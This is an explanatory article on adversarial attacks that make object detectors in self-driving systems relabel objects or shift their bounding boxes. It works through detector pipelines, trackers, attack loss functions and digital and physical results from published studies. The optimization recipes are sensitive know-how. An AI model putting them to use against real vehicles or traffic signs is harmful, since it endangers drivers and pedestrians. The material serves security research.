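# Attacks that change the class or move the box of a detected object

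## What a detector reports and which parts of the report can be attacked

An object detector is a program that takes an image and lists the objects in it. Each entry has a class label such as "stop sign", a bounding box (the rectangle that the detector draws around the object) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems, drones and security cameras depend on these lists. Modern detectors are neural networks, and an attacker can make their output wrong with a small, specially computed change to the image or a specially designed pattern printed on an object.

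Much of the research on this weakness concerns objects that vanish from the list, such as a stop sign that a car then drives past. But an attacker can also leave the object on the list and falsify its entry. In a relabeling attack, the detector still finds the stop sign but reports it as something else, such as a person. In a box-shifting attack, the label is correct but the box has the wrong position or size, which can make a parked car appear to be in the driving lane. Whether a confident wrong entry leads to worse driving than a missing one depends on how the entry comes about and what the rest of the software does with it.

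### One stop sign, from pixels to brakes

In a camera image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, suppose a stop sign fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A detector begins with far more boxes than the scene has objects. *Faster R-CNN* (2015), by Ren, He and colleagues, introduced a two-stage detector that is a frequent target in attack papers. It lays about 20,000 reference boxes over an image of this size, nine at each point of a grid. The first stage scores each box for whether it contains any object, adjusts its edges, and passes the best 300 or so on as proposals. The second stage gives every proposal a score for each class, plus one for "background", and corrects the box again.

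A one-stage detector skips the proposal stage. In the original YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015), a single pass of the network produces all 98 boxes for an image and the class scores together. YOLO multiplies the probability that a box contains an object by how well the box should fit it, and reports the product as a single confidence score. Later one-stage detectors start from many more candidates. In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues counted 163,206 for the detector RetinaNet on a 640 by 480 image, against 1,000 proposals for Faster R-CNN. The lack of a proposal stage matters to an attacker mainly because some attacks work by corrupting that stage. Chow, Liu and colleagues note in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) that those methods cannot directly attack a one-stage detector.

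Either way, the detector now has many slightly different candidate boxes on our stop sign. It discards those with low scores, then looks for duplicates among the rest by measuring how much the boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose one candidate fits the sign exactly and another lies 20 pixels to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At a distance of 50 pixels it is 5,000/15,000, or 0.33, and at 90 pixels it is only about 0.05. A difference in size also lowers IoU. A box with the right centre but half the width and half the height has an IoU of 0.25 with the true box.

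The step that removes duplicates is non-maximum suppression. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a threshold (typically an IoU of 0.5), and repeats this with whatever remains. Two features of this step matter for attacks:

- It usually runs separately for each class. A "stop sign" box and a "person" box on the same pixels do not compete, and both can end up on the list.
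- It goes by score and not by fit. If a badly placed candidate has a higher score than a well-placed one that it overlaps, the well-placed one disappears.

Miller and colleagues studied ordinary failures, without an attacker, and found that most badly placed boxes came from errors in the class scores rather than from the part of the network that computes coordinates. This suggests that an attacker can move a box without touching the coordinates, since raising the score of the wrong candidate may be enough. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attacked the class output and the box output separately and found the class output more fragile. Their comparison is only rough because it uses changes in two different error measures, but they too point out that the class scores help determine which box survives.

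Some newer detectors have no suppression step. YOLO26, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues released with *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), outputs one box per object directly. According to the same paper, most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older and still very common type, rely on suppression.

A car receives perhaps 30 images a second, and a tracker links the detections across them. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where its box will be in the next frame, looks for a new detection that overlaps the prediction, and uses it to correct the estimate. To filter out flickering errors, the tracker opens a track only after a detection has recurred for several frames, and closes one only after the object has gone undetected for longer. At 30 frames a second,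 one recommended setting is 6 frames to open a track and 60 to close it.

The planner then chooses a path and a speed. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on the AI parts of self-driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the usual sequence of modules as perception, which includes detection and tracking, then prediction of how other road users will move, then planning. The planner works from labels, positions and velocities, not from the image, so the car brakes for the line if an object is labelled "stop sign" but applies its rules for people if the label at the same spot is "person". Other sensors can sometimes reveal a false entry, since a laser scanner measures where a parked car actually is. Traffic signs have less protection because a system can read them only from camera images, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) observe in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

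### Four wrong reports

An attacker can falsify the report on our stop sign in four ways.

- **Hiding:** the list has no entry for the sign.
- **Creation:** the list has a "stop sign" where there is only a blank wall.
- **Relabeling:** a box sits on the sign, but the label is "person".
- **Box shifting:** the label is "stop sign", but the box lies 50 pixels too far right, or is half the size.

These correspond fairly well to a scheme for ordinary detector errors that Bolya, Foley and colleagues proposed in *TIDE* (2020). A wrong label with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. A right label with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localization error. A box whose IoU with every object is at most 0.1 is a background error, and an object that no other error accounts for is a miss. The scheme also has one category for duplicates and one for boxes wrong in both label and location. It is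 still in use. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) sorts predicted boxes by the same types and thresholds.

The thresholds are conventions, though, and they classify both small and large box shifts poorly. A box 20 pixels off has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct, although a tracker could register a sudden 20-pixel jump as sideways motion. A box 90 pixels off has an IoU below 0.1, so it counts as a background error plus a miss, the same as creating one object and hiding another. The boundary between shifting a box and hiding one while creating another is a matter of definition.

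Standard accuracy scores count a stop sign reported as a person as two errors, a missing stop sign and a false person. If a paper gives only the drop in accuracy, or only the share of frames without a "stop sign" entry, a reader cannot tell whether the detector missed the sign or mislabeled it. Chow and colleagues ran an attack designed to cause any kind of error, which cut one YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision (the standard accuracy score) from 83.43% to 0.56%. The kind of error varied from image to image.

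### Two conditions at once

Relabeling and box shifting are harder to define than the other two because each must both remove the true report and replace it with a chosen false one.

To remove the true report, an attacker must defeat every candidate that could carry it. If even one well-placed candidate still has a "stop sign" score above the threshold, the stop sign stays on the list. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason a detector is harder to attack than a program that assigns one label to a whole picture. The paper describes printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN reported as a person. To plant the false report, the attacker needs only one candidate, but it must carry the chosen label, score above the threshold and lie where the attacker wants it.

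For relabeling, meeting one of the two conditions partly helps meet the other. Faster R-CNN's class scores for a proposal form a probability distribution, so raising the "person" score lowers the combined score of the other classes. Box shifting lacks this advantage because the candidates in the right and wrong places have separate scores. However, the detector's suppression step deletes the true box if the shifted box outscores it and still overlaps it by more than 0.5. With our 100-pixel sign, that works for shifts of up to 33 pixels. For a larger shift, the attacker has to suppress the true box by other means or push the coordinates of all the candidates in the same direction.

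Not all papers check both conditions. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the chosen class had the highest score of all detected classes, because a detector can report one sign as both a stop sign and a person. Chow and colleagues, in an example where a stop sign becomes an umbrella, required a box with the chosen label that still sufficiently overlaps the original box. Their formula does not require the "stop sign" entry to be gone. A sign reported as "stop sign" with confidence 0.8 and as "umbrella" with 0.6 would pass their test but fail the one in *ShapeShifter*, and a planner that received both entries would presumably still stop.

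### What the attacker knows and can touch

A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong output, such as labeling a stop sign as a person. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, such as any label other than "stop sign".

A white-box attacker has the detector's structure and weights, and can therefore calculate how changing each pixel would alter each score. A black-box attacker has neither, but can train a substitute model on the real detector's outputs, or make the pattern against a public detector and hope that it also works on the hidden one, which researchers call transfer. The success of transfer varies widely. Images that Chow and colleagues made against the detector SSD300 lowered YOLOv3's accuracy from 83.43% to 56.87%, while images made against Faster R-CNN lowered it only to 79.47%. Some of their transferred images fooled the second detector, but not with the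 intended effect. This is a bigger problem for relabeling, which requires one particular mistake, than for attacks that only need the detector to fail.

Digital attacks change an image's pixel values after the camera has taken it. The changes can be tiny. In the experiments just mentioned, Chow and colleagues altered no pixel by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. A physical attacker cannot edit the image and has to change the scene in front of the camera, usually with a sticker or a printed sign. The pattern then has to work despite the effects of the printer, the lens and the weather, and from a viewpoint that changes as the car approaches.

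The standard answer to this is expectation over transformation. At each step of the optimization, the attacker's program pastes the current pattern into a scene at random sizes, angles, positions and sometimes brightness levels, and adjusts the pattern to work well on average across these versions. The result is limited by how well the program simulates real variation. Pavlitska and colleagues report an early objection that synthetic transformations are too narrow to model physical conditions, which led one group to add photographs of real signs taken from different distances and in different light.

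### Success in a frame and success on the road

Most attack papers report frame-level success, the share of images in which the detector makes the intended mistake. A passenger cares about system-level success, the share of trials in which the whole vehicle does something wrong. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and named the general lack of system-level tests as one of the field's main gaps.

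The tracker is one reason why the two differ. With the 60-frame setting above, an attacker has to hide the sign in 60 consecutive frames before the track closes. Jia and colleagues concluded that even a 98% success rate per frame is not enough. The arithmetic bears them out: if frames fail independently, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.98 to the power of 60, about 30%. But the figure hangs on the setting. Baidu's Apollo driving software closes a track after 6 missing frames, and there the same attack would succeed in a given run of 6 about 89% of the time. (Successive frames look alike, so independence is itself a crude assumption.)

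Distance is another reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with published hiding patterns and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted the car's detections of it at the rates measured on film. The best pattern succeeded in 71.2% of frames against the detector YOLOv2. In ten runs at each speed, from 25 to 35 miles per hour, no pattern ever made the car cross the stop line.

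The 71.2% looks much weaker in the detailed results. It is the plain average over nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 did not find even a clean sign in the five farthest bands, which start at 20 metres. The pattern lowered the detection rate only within the last 10 metres, from 100% to 90% and then to 58% just before the sign. That is too late to matter, because a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop and must already have begun to brake.

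Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the vehicle. Earlier work had drawn the sign's simulated size evenly from a range, but a car at constant speed records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, near one. They matched the sizes to that pattern and concentrated on the distances at which the car still has to decide. Violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average, and for one detector at 35 miles per hour they rose from no runs to every run. The gap between the two measures therefore does not guarantee safety. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the original failure as a central reason to test on real hardware, in a closed loop where the car's movements change what the camera records next.

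Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial sign readers commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the system could store the sign, whereas a creation attack has to work only once. A relabeling attack would seem to have to keep the true sign from ever being stored and get the false one stored at least once.

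## How an attack changes the class or moves the box

Attacking a detector uses the same mathematics as training one. In training, a program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct answer (the loss), and uses the gradient to change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe their attack as this process in reverse. The program keeps the weights fixed, replaces the correct answer with a false one, and changes the pixels instead.

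Relabeling and box-shifting attacks therefore differ mainly in the false output the attacker wants and in the loss that measures how far the detector's output is from it. A workable loss is much easier to write for labels than for boxes.

### One picture, one label

The simplest target is a classifier, a program that gives a whole picture one label. Chen and colleagues start from this case in *ShapeShifter*, with an objective that in slightly simplified notation reads:

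$$\min_{x'} \; L(F(x'),\,y') \;+\; c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the altered one. $F(x')$ is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes, and $y'$ is the class that the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier gives $y'$ a high probability. A common choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that probability. If the attacker wants "person", the loss is 4.6 when the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

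The second term adds up the squared differences between the old and new pixels, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight they get. A lower $c$ allows a more conspicuous pattern, which also survives more distortion. Chen and colleagues found that squared differences don't match human judgement well. When they set $c$ low enough for a robust pattern, people had trouble recognizing the result as a stop sign. The researchers therefore changed only the red area and left the white lettering alone.

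*TOG* uses a hard limit instead of a penalty, the same 0.031 per pixel as in the experiments described earlier. Each step moves every pixel by 0.008 in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the program then cuts any change larger than the limit back to 0.031. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches the limit on the fourth step.

### Many views of one pattern

A picture optimized in this way usually stops working when the camera moves. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for classifiers, replaces the single loss with an average. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, it becomes:

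$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim B,\;t\sim T}\big[\,L(F(M_t(b,x')),\,y')\,\big] \;+\; c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

Now $x$ and $x'$ are pictures of the object alone, say a stop sign. $B$ is a collection of background photographs, and $T$ is a range of transformations such as rotations and changes of size. $M_t(b,x')$ transforms the sign by $t$ and pastes it into the background $b$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all backgrounds and transformations, which the program estimates from the random versions it tries at each step.

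Robustness has a price in visibility. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. In their experiments, flat pictures that had to survive rotation, rescaling, noise and shifts needed a mean colour change of $5.6\times10^{-5}$ per pixel by their measure. Textures for three-dimensional objects, which had to work from any side, needed $5.9\times10^{-3}$, about a hundred times as much. (The two sets used different objects, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

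An average can also hide failures. The 200 simulated three-dimensional objects fooled the classifier in 83.4% of views on average, but the standard deviation across objects was 21.7 percentage points, so some fooled it far less often. The formula also gives each view the weight it has in $T$, whether or not a car would make a decision at that distance. Wang and colleagues in effect chose a better $T$ when they matched the simulated sign sizes to those an approaching car records, which made far more simulated cars run the stop line.

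### From one label to hundreds of proposals

A pattern made for a classifier does little to a detector. *DPatch* (2018) tested one that makes classifiers see a toaster in any picture, and it failed against Faster R-CNN, which starts from about 20,000 regions. The paper concluded that an attack has to go after the class and the box coordinates together. *ShapeShifter*, from the same year, shows that for relabeling the class alone can be enough, provided that the attack covers every proposal:

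$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim B,\;t\sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(F(r_i),\,y')\right] \;+\; c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

The boxes $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are the proposals that the detector's first stage passes on for the composed image, and $F(r_i)$ is the second stage's list of class probabilities for $r_i$. Everything else is as before.

Although the loss is averaged over proposals, most of the change at each step goes to those that still give the true answer. This matters because a single proposal still classified as "stop sign" can keep the true entry on the list. With the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is a proposal's probability for "person", the push on its raw "person" score is proportional to $1-p$. A proposal at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one at 0.01 gets 0.99.

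The proposals change whenever the pattern changes, but the first stage prunes them with non-maximum suppression, which gives no useful gradient. It either keeps or discards each proposal, so a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the surviving set as it was and occasionally swaps one proposal for another abruptly. Chen and colleagues therefore rerun the first stage at each step, treat the surviving proposals as constants for that step, and compute the gradient through the second stage only.

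This is an approximation because the gradient ignores the possibility that a new pattern will produce new proposals, including some that the second stage might label "stop sign". The next step includes those proposals in the average, but the process is not guaranteed to converge. Chen and colleagues say only that the approximation was good enough in practice, and their results with printed signs support this.

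In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) weight each candidate box by its IoU with the true box, so that their attack concentrates on the candidates most likely to give the correct detection. They reject two other methods for this attack, which also has to search for the best position of the pattern. Attacking only the highest-scoring box is unstable, because which box scores highest keeps changing. Attacking all the candidates equally wastes effort on boxes that fit the object badly.

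Their class objective lowers the score of the true class without specifying a replacement, so it can either relabel an object or hide it. They attacked one photograph of a person with three arrangements of patches, all optimized with the same attack loss. With two of them, Faster R-CNN labeled the person a bird, at 96% and 76% confidence. With the third, it detected nothing. An attacker who needs the object relabeled has to put the wanted class $y'$ into the formula.

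Some target classes $y'$ are harder to reach than others. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" because they are fairly close to a stop sign in size and shape. They noticed that the detector could find some classes, such as kites, even when the objects were small in the image, but could not detect a truck below a certain size. It may therefore be impossible to make the detector classify a distant stop sign as a truck, however long the optimization runs.

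### Keeping the box still while the label changes

The *ShapeShifter* objective has no term for the box, so it doesn't constrain the second stage's corrections to the coordinates. *TOG* does constrain them. Chow and colleagues take the detector's output on the clean image, replace the labels with false ones, and keep the boxes. They then minimize the complete training loss of YOLOv3, which has separate parts for whether a box contains an object, where the box lies, and what class it has. The first two parts start near their minimum because the detector already predicts those boxes. They rise only if the altered pixels change those predictions, so minimizing the loss holds the boxes in place. In their later formulation, Chow and colleagues concentrate on the class part.

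A traffic light makes the problem harder because an attacker can hardly cover the lamp itself. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, put a printed poster below the light and tried to make the detector report red as green. Their loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{cls}} + \beta L_{\text{box}} + \gamma L_{\text{tv}} + \delta L_{\text{green}}$$

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set by hand. The terms work as follows.

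- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the detector's ordinary classification loss, with "green" as the supposedly correct answer.
- $L_{\text{box}}$ is its ordinary localization loss, with the light's true box as the answer. It grows if the reported box drifts off the light.
- $L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels of the poster. It is zero for a uniform surface and large for fine-grained noise, so it favours smooth patterns.
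- $L_{\text{green}}$ penalizes green areas on the poster, which the program measures after blurring the green channel.

The last term is needed because a poster that simply resembles a green light can add "green" to the list as a second object below the lamp. That is a creation attack, and the red light may well stay on the list.

On four collections of street photographs, the classification and smoothness terms were enough to produce stable label changes. The lights in those images are small, with average boxes between 11 by 23 and 35 by 56 pixels. Pavlitska and colleagues used the box term for a mobile construction-site light, which filled much more of the picture.

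The attack with the box term worked on digital images, but with a printed poster the red report disappeared and no green one took its place, so the attack hid the light instead of relabeling it. The group then mapped which parts of the image contributed most to a "green" result. The poster made without the box term had an area along its top that contributed strongly, which the poster made with the term lacked. The earlier green report may therefore have come from the poster rather than the lamp, and the box term may have removed the part of the poster that produced it. If so, the earlier "relabeling" was close to hiding the red light and creating a green one just beneath it. Neither the box term nor the green term succeeded in the later trials at fixed traffic lights.

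### How far a false box can move

For a box-shifting attack the false answer is a position, and the attacker has to decide which one. Zhu and colleagues left this open. Their localization loss is

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i w_i\,R_x(b_i)$$

where $b_i$ is a candidate box on the object, $w_i$ its IoU with the true box, and $R_x(b_i)$ the horizontal correction that the detector applies to it. Minimizing the sum pushes all the corrections the same way. In one example on a driving video, the reported box ended up with an IoU of 40.63% with the true one. The loss gives a direction but no destination, and it has no term for confidence.

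A tracker makes the destination important. If the false box lies too close to the true one, the object's estimated motion barely changes. If it lies too far away, the tracker does not match it to the object at all and treats it as a possible new one. Jia and colleagues therefore searched for the largest shift that the tracker would still accept:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{M}(d+\delta,\;k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{M}\le\lambda_{\text{match}},\;\; \mathrm{IoU}(d+\delta,\;\text{patch})\ge\gamma$$

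Here $d$ is the true detection, $\delta$ is the shift, and $k$ is the tracker's record of the object. $\mathcal{M}$ is the tracker's matching cost, which rises as the overlap falls, and $\lambda_{\text{match}}$ is the highest cost at which the tracker makes a match. The last condition requires the false box to overlap the adversarial patch by at least $\gamma$, because a patch affects nearby predictions most easily.

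Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) simplified the search in *ControlLoc* so that the attacker needs to know less about the tracker. They get the target box $B_t$ by sliding a copy of the true box $B_o$ in the wanted direction until its IoU with $B_o$ falls to the matching threshold $T_{\text{IoU}}$. They argue that this threshold is similar across common trackers, so the attacker need not know the rest of the algorithm.

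How far is that in metres? Take two boxes of equal width $w$ and height $h$, one shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of the width. They share an area of $(1-s)wh$. Together they cover $2wh-(1-s)wh=(1+s)wh$. So

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{1-s}{1+s},\qquad s=\frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

For a car 1.8 metres wide that the camera sees squarely from behind, the largest shifts are:

| Matching threshold (IoU) | Largest shift, as a share of width | Largest shift for a 1.8 m car |
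|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 m |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.97 m |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.47 m |

The thresholds here are illustrative, not the settings of a particular product. By the same formula, the 40.63% in Zhu and colleagues' example corresponds to a shift of 0.42 widths, if the box kept its size and moved only sideways. A tracker with a threshold of 0.3 would still match that box, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would not.

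A false box of the wrong size can't move as far before its overlap falls below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one that is 20% too narrow can move only 0.30 widths instead of 0.33. The actual limit also depends on how well the tracker has predicted the object's motion, because the tracker compares each new detection with its prediction rather than with the true box.

A displacement of less than a metre in one frame matters mostly because the tracker uses it to estimate the object's velocity. At 30 frames a second, a jump of 0.60 metres between two frames amounts to a sideways speed of 18 metres per second. The tracker blends each new position with its prediction, so its velocity estimate changes by less than that, but still in the direction the attacker chose.

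### Raising one box and lowering another

Once $B_t$ is fixed, the attacker needs the detector to report a box there and none at the true place. If the shift is at most a third of the box's width, the attack only has to score the false box higher than the true one, as with the stop sign earlier, because suppression then deletes the true box. But a tracker with a matching threshold of 0.3 allows a shift of 0.54 widths, and at that distance suppression keeps both boxes, so the attack must also lower the true box's score.

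Ma and colleagues begin by sorting the detector's candidates, before suppression, into two groups. $B_f$ holds the candidates best placed to become the false box, and $B_e$ those to erase. The score loss acts on both:

$$L_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{|B_e|}\sum_{j\in B_e}[q_j>\tau]\;q_j^2\;+\;\mu\,\frac{1}{|B_f|}\sum_{j\in B_f}(1-q_j)^2$$

The confidence $q_j$ of candidate $j$ is the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by its highest class score. The groups contain $|B_e|$ and $|B_f|$ candidates, and $\mu$ is a weight. The bracket equals 1 if the confidence exceeds the reporting threshold $\tau$ and 0 if not. A true candidate at 0.9 adds 0.81 to its sum, but it adds nothing once it drops below the threshold, so the program stops adjusting the pattern to lower its confidence. The second sum falls as the false candidates approach a confidence of 1.

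The formula uses the highest class score, whichever class that is, so it doesn't ensure that the false box is labeled "car". The box presumably usually gets that label anyway, because the candidate still covers most of a car, but an attacker who had to control both the label and the position would need another term in the formula.

The regression loss then moves the chosen candidates onto the target:

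$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{|B_f|}\sum_{j\in B_f}\Big[-\log \mathrm{IoU}(j,B_t)\;+\;\beta\,\lVert \mathrm{centre}(j)-\mathrm{centre}(B_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first, logarithmic part is zero if candidate $j$ coincides with $B_t$ and grows as their IoU falls. The second is the squared distance between the two centres, with weight $\beta$. Both are useful because IoU does not distinguish a box of the wrong size from one in the wrong place. The well-centred box of half the width and height in the earlier example has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a full-sized box that lies 0.6 widths to one side. The first part is 1.39 for both. Only the centre distance distinguishes them, and the tracked object's apparent motion comes from its centre.

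The attack uses a measure similar to the localization loss that trains YOLOv4, but with a false box as the target. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) writes out that loss, which also combines IoU with the distance between centres and adds a term for the box's proportions. Newer work still uses the same parts. *SwitchPatch* (2025) builds its detector losses from object, class and box terms, and *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) raises the confidence of all candidates while shrinking their boxes, which makes the detector report more objects than there are.

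### Why adding the losses fails

The obvious way to pursue two goals is to minimize a weighted sum. Jia and colleagues did so, with one loss to erase the true box and another, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to create the false one. Their printed formula contains an internal conflict. Both losses run over the same candidates, namely those that contain the centre of the false position. The first includes $q^2$, which favours a low confidence, and the second $(1-q)^2$, which favours a high one. Leaving the other terms aside, the sum $q^2+\lambda(1-q)^2$ is smallest at

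$$q=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.09 for $\lambda=0.1$, 0.5 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.91 for $\lambda=10$. The candidates should all fade or all stay, depending on the weight. This is close to what Ma and colleagues saw when they rebuilt the attack. At low weights the object vanished from the list, and at high weights its box hardly changed or several boxes appeared.

Sorting the candidates into separate groups removes that conflict but leaves another. Ma and colleagues also tried the sum $L_{\text{reg}}+\eta L_{\text{score}}$ with their own two losses. The false candidate starts with a very low confidence, where its gradient is weak. Networks usually produce such a score with a sigmoid, a curve that maps a raw number to the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. In a simplified calculation with a single score $q$, the gradient of $(1-q)^2$ with respect to the raw number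 has size $2q(1-q)^2$. This is 0.29 at a confidence of 0.3 but only 0.02 at 0.01, about fifteen times smaller.

The regression loss does not have this problem because it does not depend on confidence. It therefore dominates the sum from the first step, and the program refines the position of a box that the detector does not yet report. With $\eta$ at 1, 10 or 100, the part of the loss meant to make the detector report the false box barely fell. At 1,000 it fell, but the position stayed wrong, and a badly placed box does not match the tracker's record.

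The solution in *ControlLoc* is to use one loss at a time:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}L_{\text{reg}} & \text{if a false box survives suppression and no true box does}\\ L_{\text{score}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program checks the detector's final list at every step. While the true box is on the list or the false one is missing, the program works only on the scores. Once the list contains the false box but not the true one, it works on the false box's position instead. If correcting the position brings the true box back, the program returns to the scores at the next step. Ma and colleagues include the smoothness term at every step.

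This order suits the problem because the score loss only has to be low enough to leave the false box as the only one on the list. After that, raising the box's confidence from 0.7 to 0.9 gains nothing, but a weighted sum would keep adjusting the pattern to raise it, using changes that are needed to get the position right.

Two comparisons suggest that switching makes the difference, but neither is conclusive. Success rates are several times higher than with Jia and colleagues' attack, but the two attacks differ in their choice of candidates and placement of the patch as well as in their losses. The comparison of loss curves is cleaner because it keeps the losses and varies only how the program combines them. However, it covers only four values of the weight $\eta$, so it does not rule out that another value, or a weight that changes during the optimization, would work as well as switching.

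Choi and Tian give independent reasons to expect a conflict. They attacked YOLOv4 separately through its class loss and its location loss, then plotted the altered images on a two-dimensional map. The two groups did not overlap, and images altered using the loss for whether a box contains an object lay between them. Choi and Tian infer that the class and location gradients point in different directions, but they say a joint attack is still possible. Their attacks were untargeted and such maps distort distances, so this is suggestive at most. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) makes the related point that, in hiding attacks, the candidate box that overlaps the object best may have a low score, so a loss that treats overlap and confidence as independent can target a box that doesn't matter.

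Attacks that sum several losses can still succeed. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a box loss, a score loss and a smoothness loss with fixed weights, and its printed patches confuse trackers of pedestrians. The box loss includes $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ between the person's box and a false box that the detector draws around the patch. When the two boxes are similar enough, the tracker can assign the person's identity to the patch. The box loss also penalizes the width and height of the person's box. This penalty alone would shrink the box to nothing, but Long and colleagues observed that the IoU term counteracted it.

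*PapMOT* has an easier goal, which probably explains the difference. It can use any false box that overlaps the person well, and the patch is itself an object that the detector can draw that box around. *ControlLoc* needs a box at a specific offset, where no object has matching edges.

### What the objectives leave out

All of these formulas measure how a simulated image affects the output of a detector whose weights the attacker knows. A low loss predicts what happens after that output but does not measure it.

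Printing is the first step that can make the prediction wrong. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write down the true range of physical conditions, so $T$ is always a substitute. They printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier gave the intended class in 82% of the turtle photos but only 59% of the baseball photos. The 2024 version of *ControlLoc* used printed patches, but in the version published in 2025 Ma and colleagues call static patches insufficient and show the pattern on a monitor. A printed patch cannot change between frames, and the attack needs one image that moves the box followed by others that hide the object.

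That sequence also depends heavily on the tracker. Jia and colleagues use the box-creating loss only for the first attacked frame. After that they set its weight to zero and only erase the object, relying on the tracker to continue the false motion. Whether it does depends on how strongly it weights a new detection against its prediction and how long it keeps an unmatched object. The detector loss includes neither quantity. *ControlLoc* represents the tracker only by the number $T_{\text{IoU}}$.

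None of the losses above includes the planner. A pattern can minimise all of them and shift the detected box of a parked car by 0.60 metres, but the vehicle has no reason to brake if the car is two metres from the lane and the tracker discounts the jump.

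## Experiments on digital images

An attacker who edits pixels directly avoids the complications of a physical attack, so digital experiments show roughly the most that an attack can achieve. In these experiments, researchers have made detectors lose almost all their correct detections. It is much less clear how often the detectors reported the false class or position that the attacker wanted, because most studies measured only the loss of correct detections.

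### Relabeling every object in a picture

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, ran one of the first tests on a large collection of images. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, randomly assigns a wrong class to each class of object in an image, so every dog might be assigned the label "train". It then changes the pixels to lower each proposal's score for the true class and raise its score for the assigned one.

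*ShapeShifter* recomputes the proposals at every step, since they can change. Xie and colleagues instead raised the IoU threshold for suppression in the detector's first stage from 0.7 to 0.9 while they computed the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. Almost any new proposal would then lie within a few pixels of one that the attack had already covered.

An attack on four versions of Faster R-CNN reduced their mean average precision from between 58.7% and 72.1% to between 2.0% and 5.9%. The experiment used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes of object. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same pixel changes left precision within half a point of its original value, so the damage came from the specific pattern of the changes and not from the amount of noise.

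The program pushes each proposal toward an assigned label, but it stops working on that proposal as soon as the true class no longer has the highest score, whichever class has replaced it. The accuracy score does not measure whether the detector reports the assigned label, so these figures don't show, for example, that dogs were detected as trains. Chow and colleagues later classed the method as untargeted.

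In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues compared hiding, creation and relabeling attacks on the same detectors, with the same limit on pixel changes and ten steps per image. One relabeling attack targeted the class that the detector ranked second most likely, and the other targeted the class it ranked least likely. The table gives the mean average precision in per cent.

| Detector and test set | No attack | Hiding | Creation | Relabeling, second most likely class | Relabeling, least likely class |
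|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
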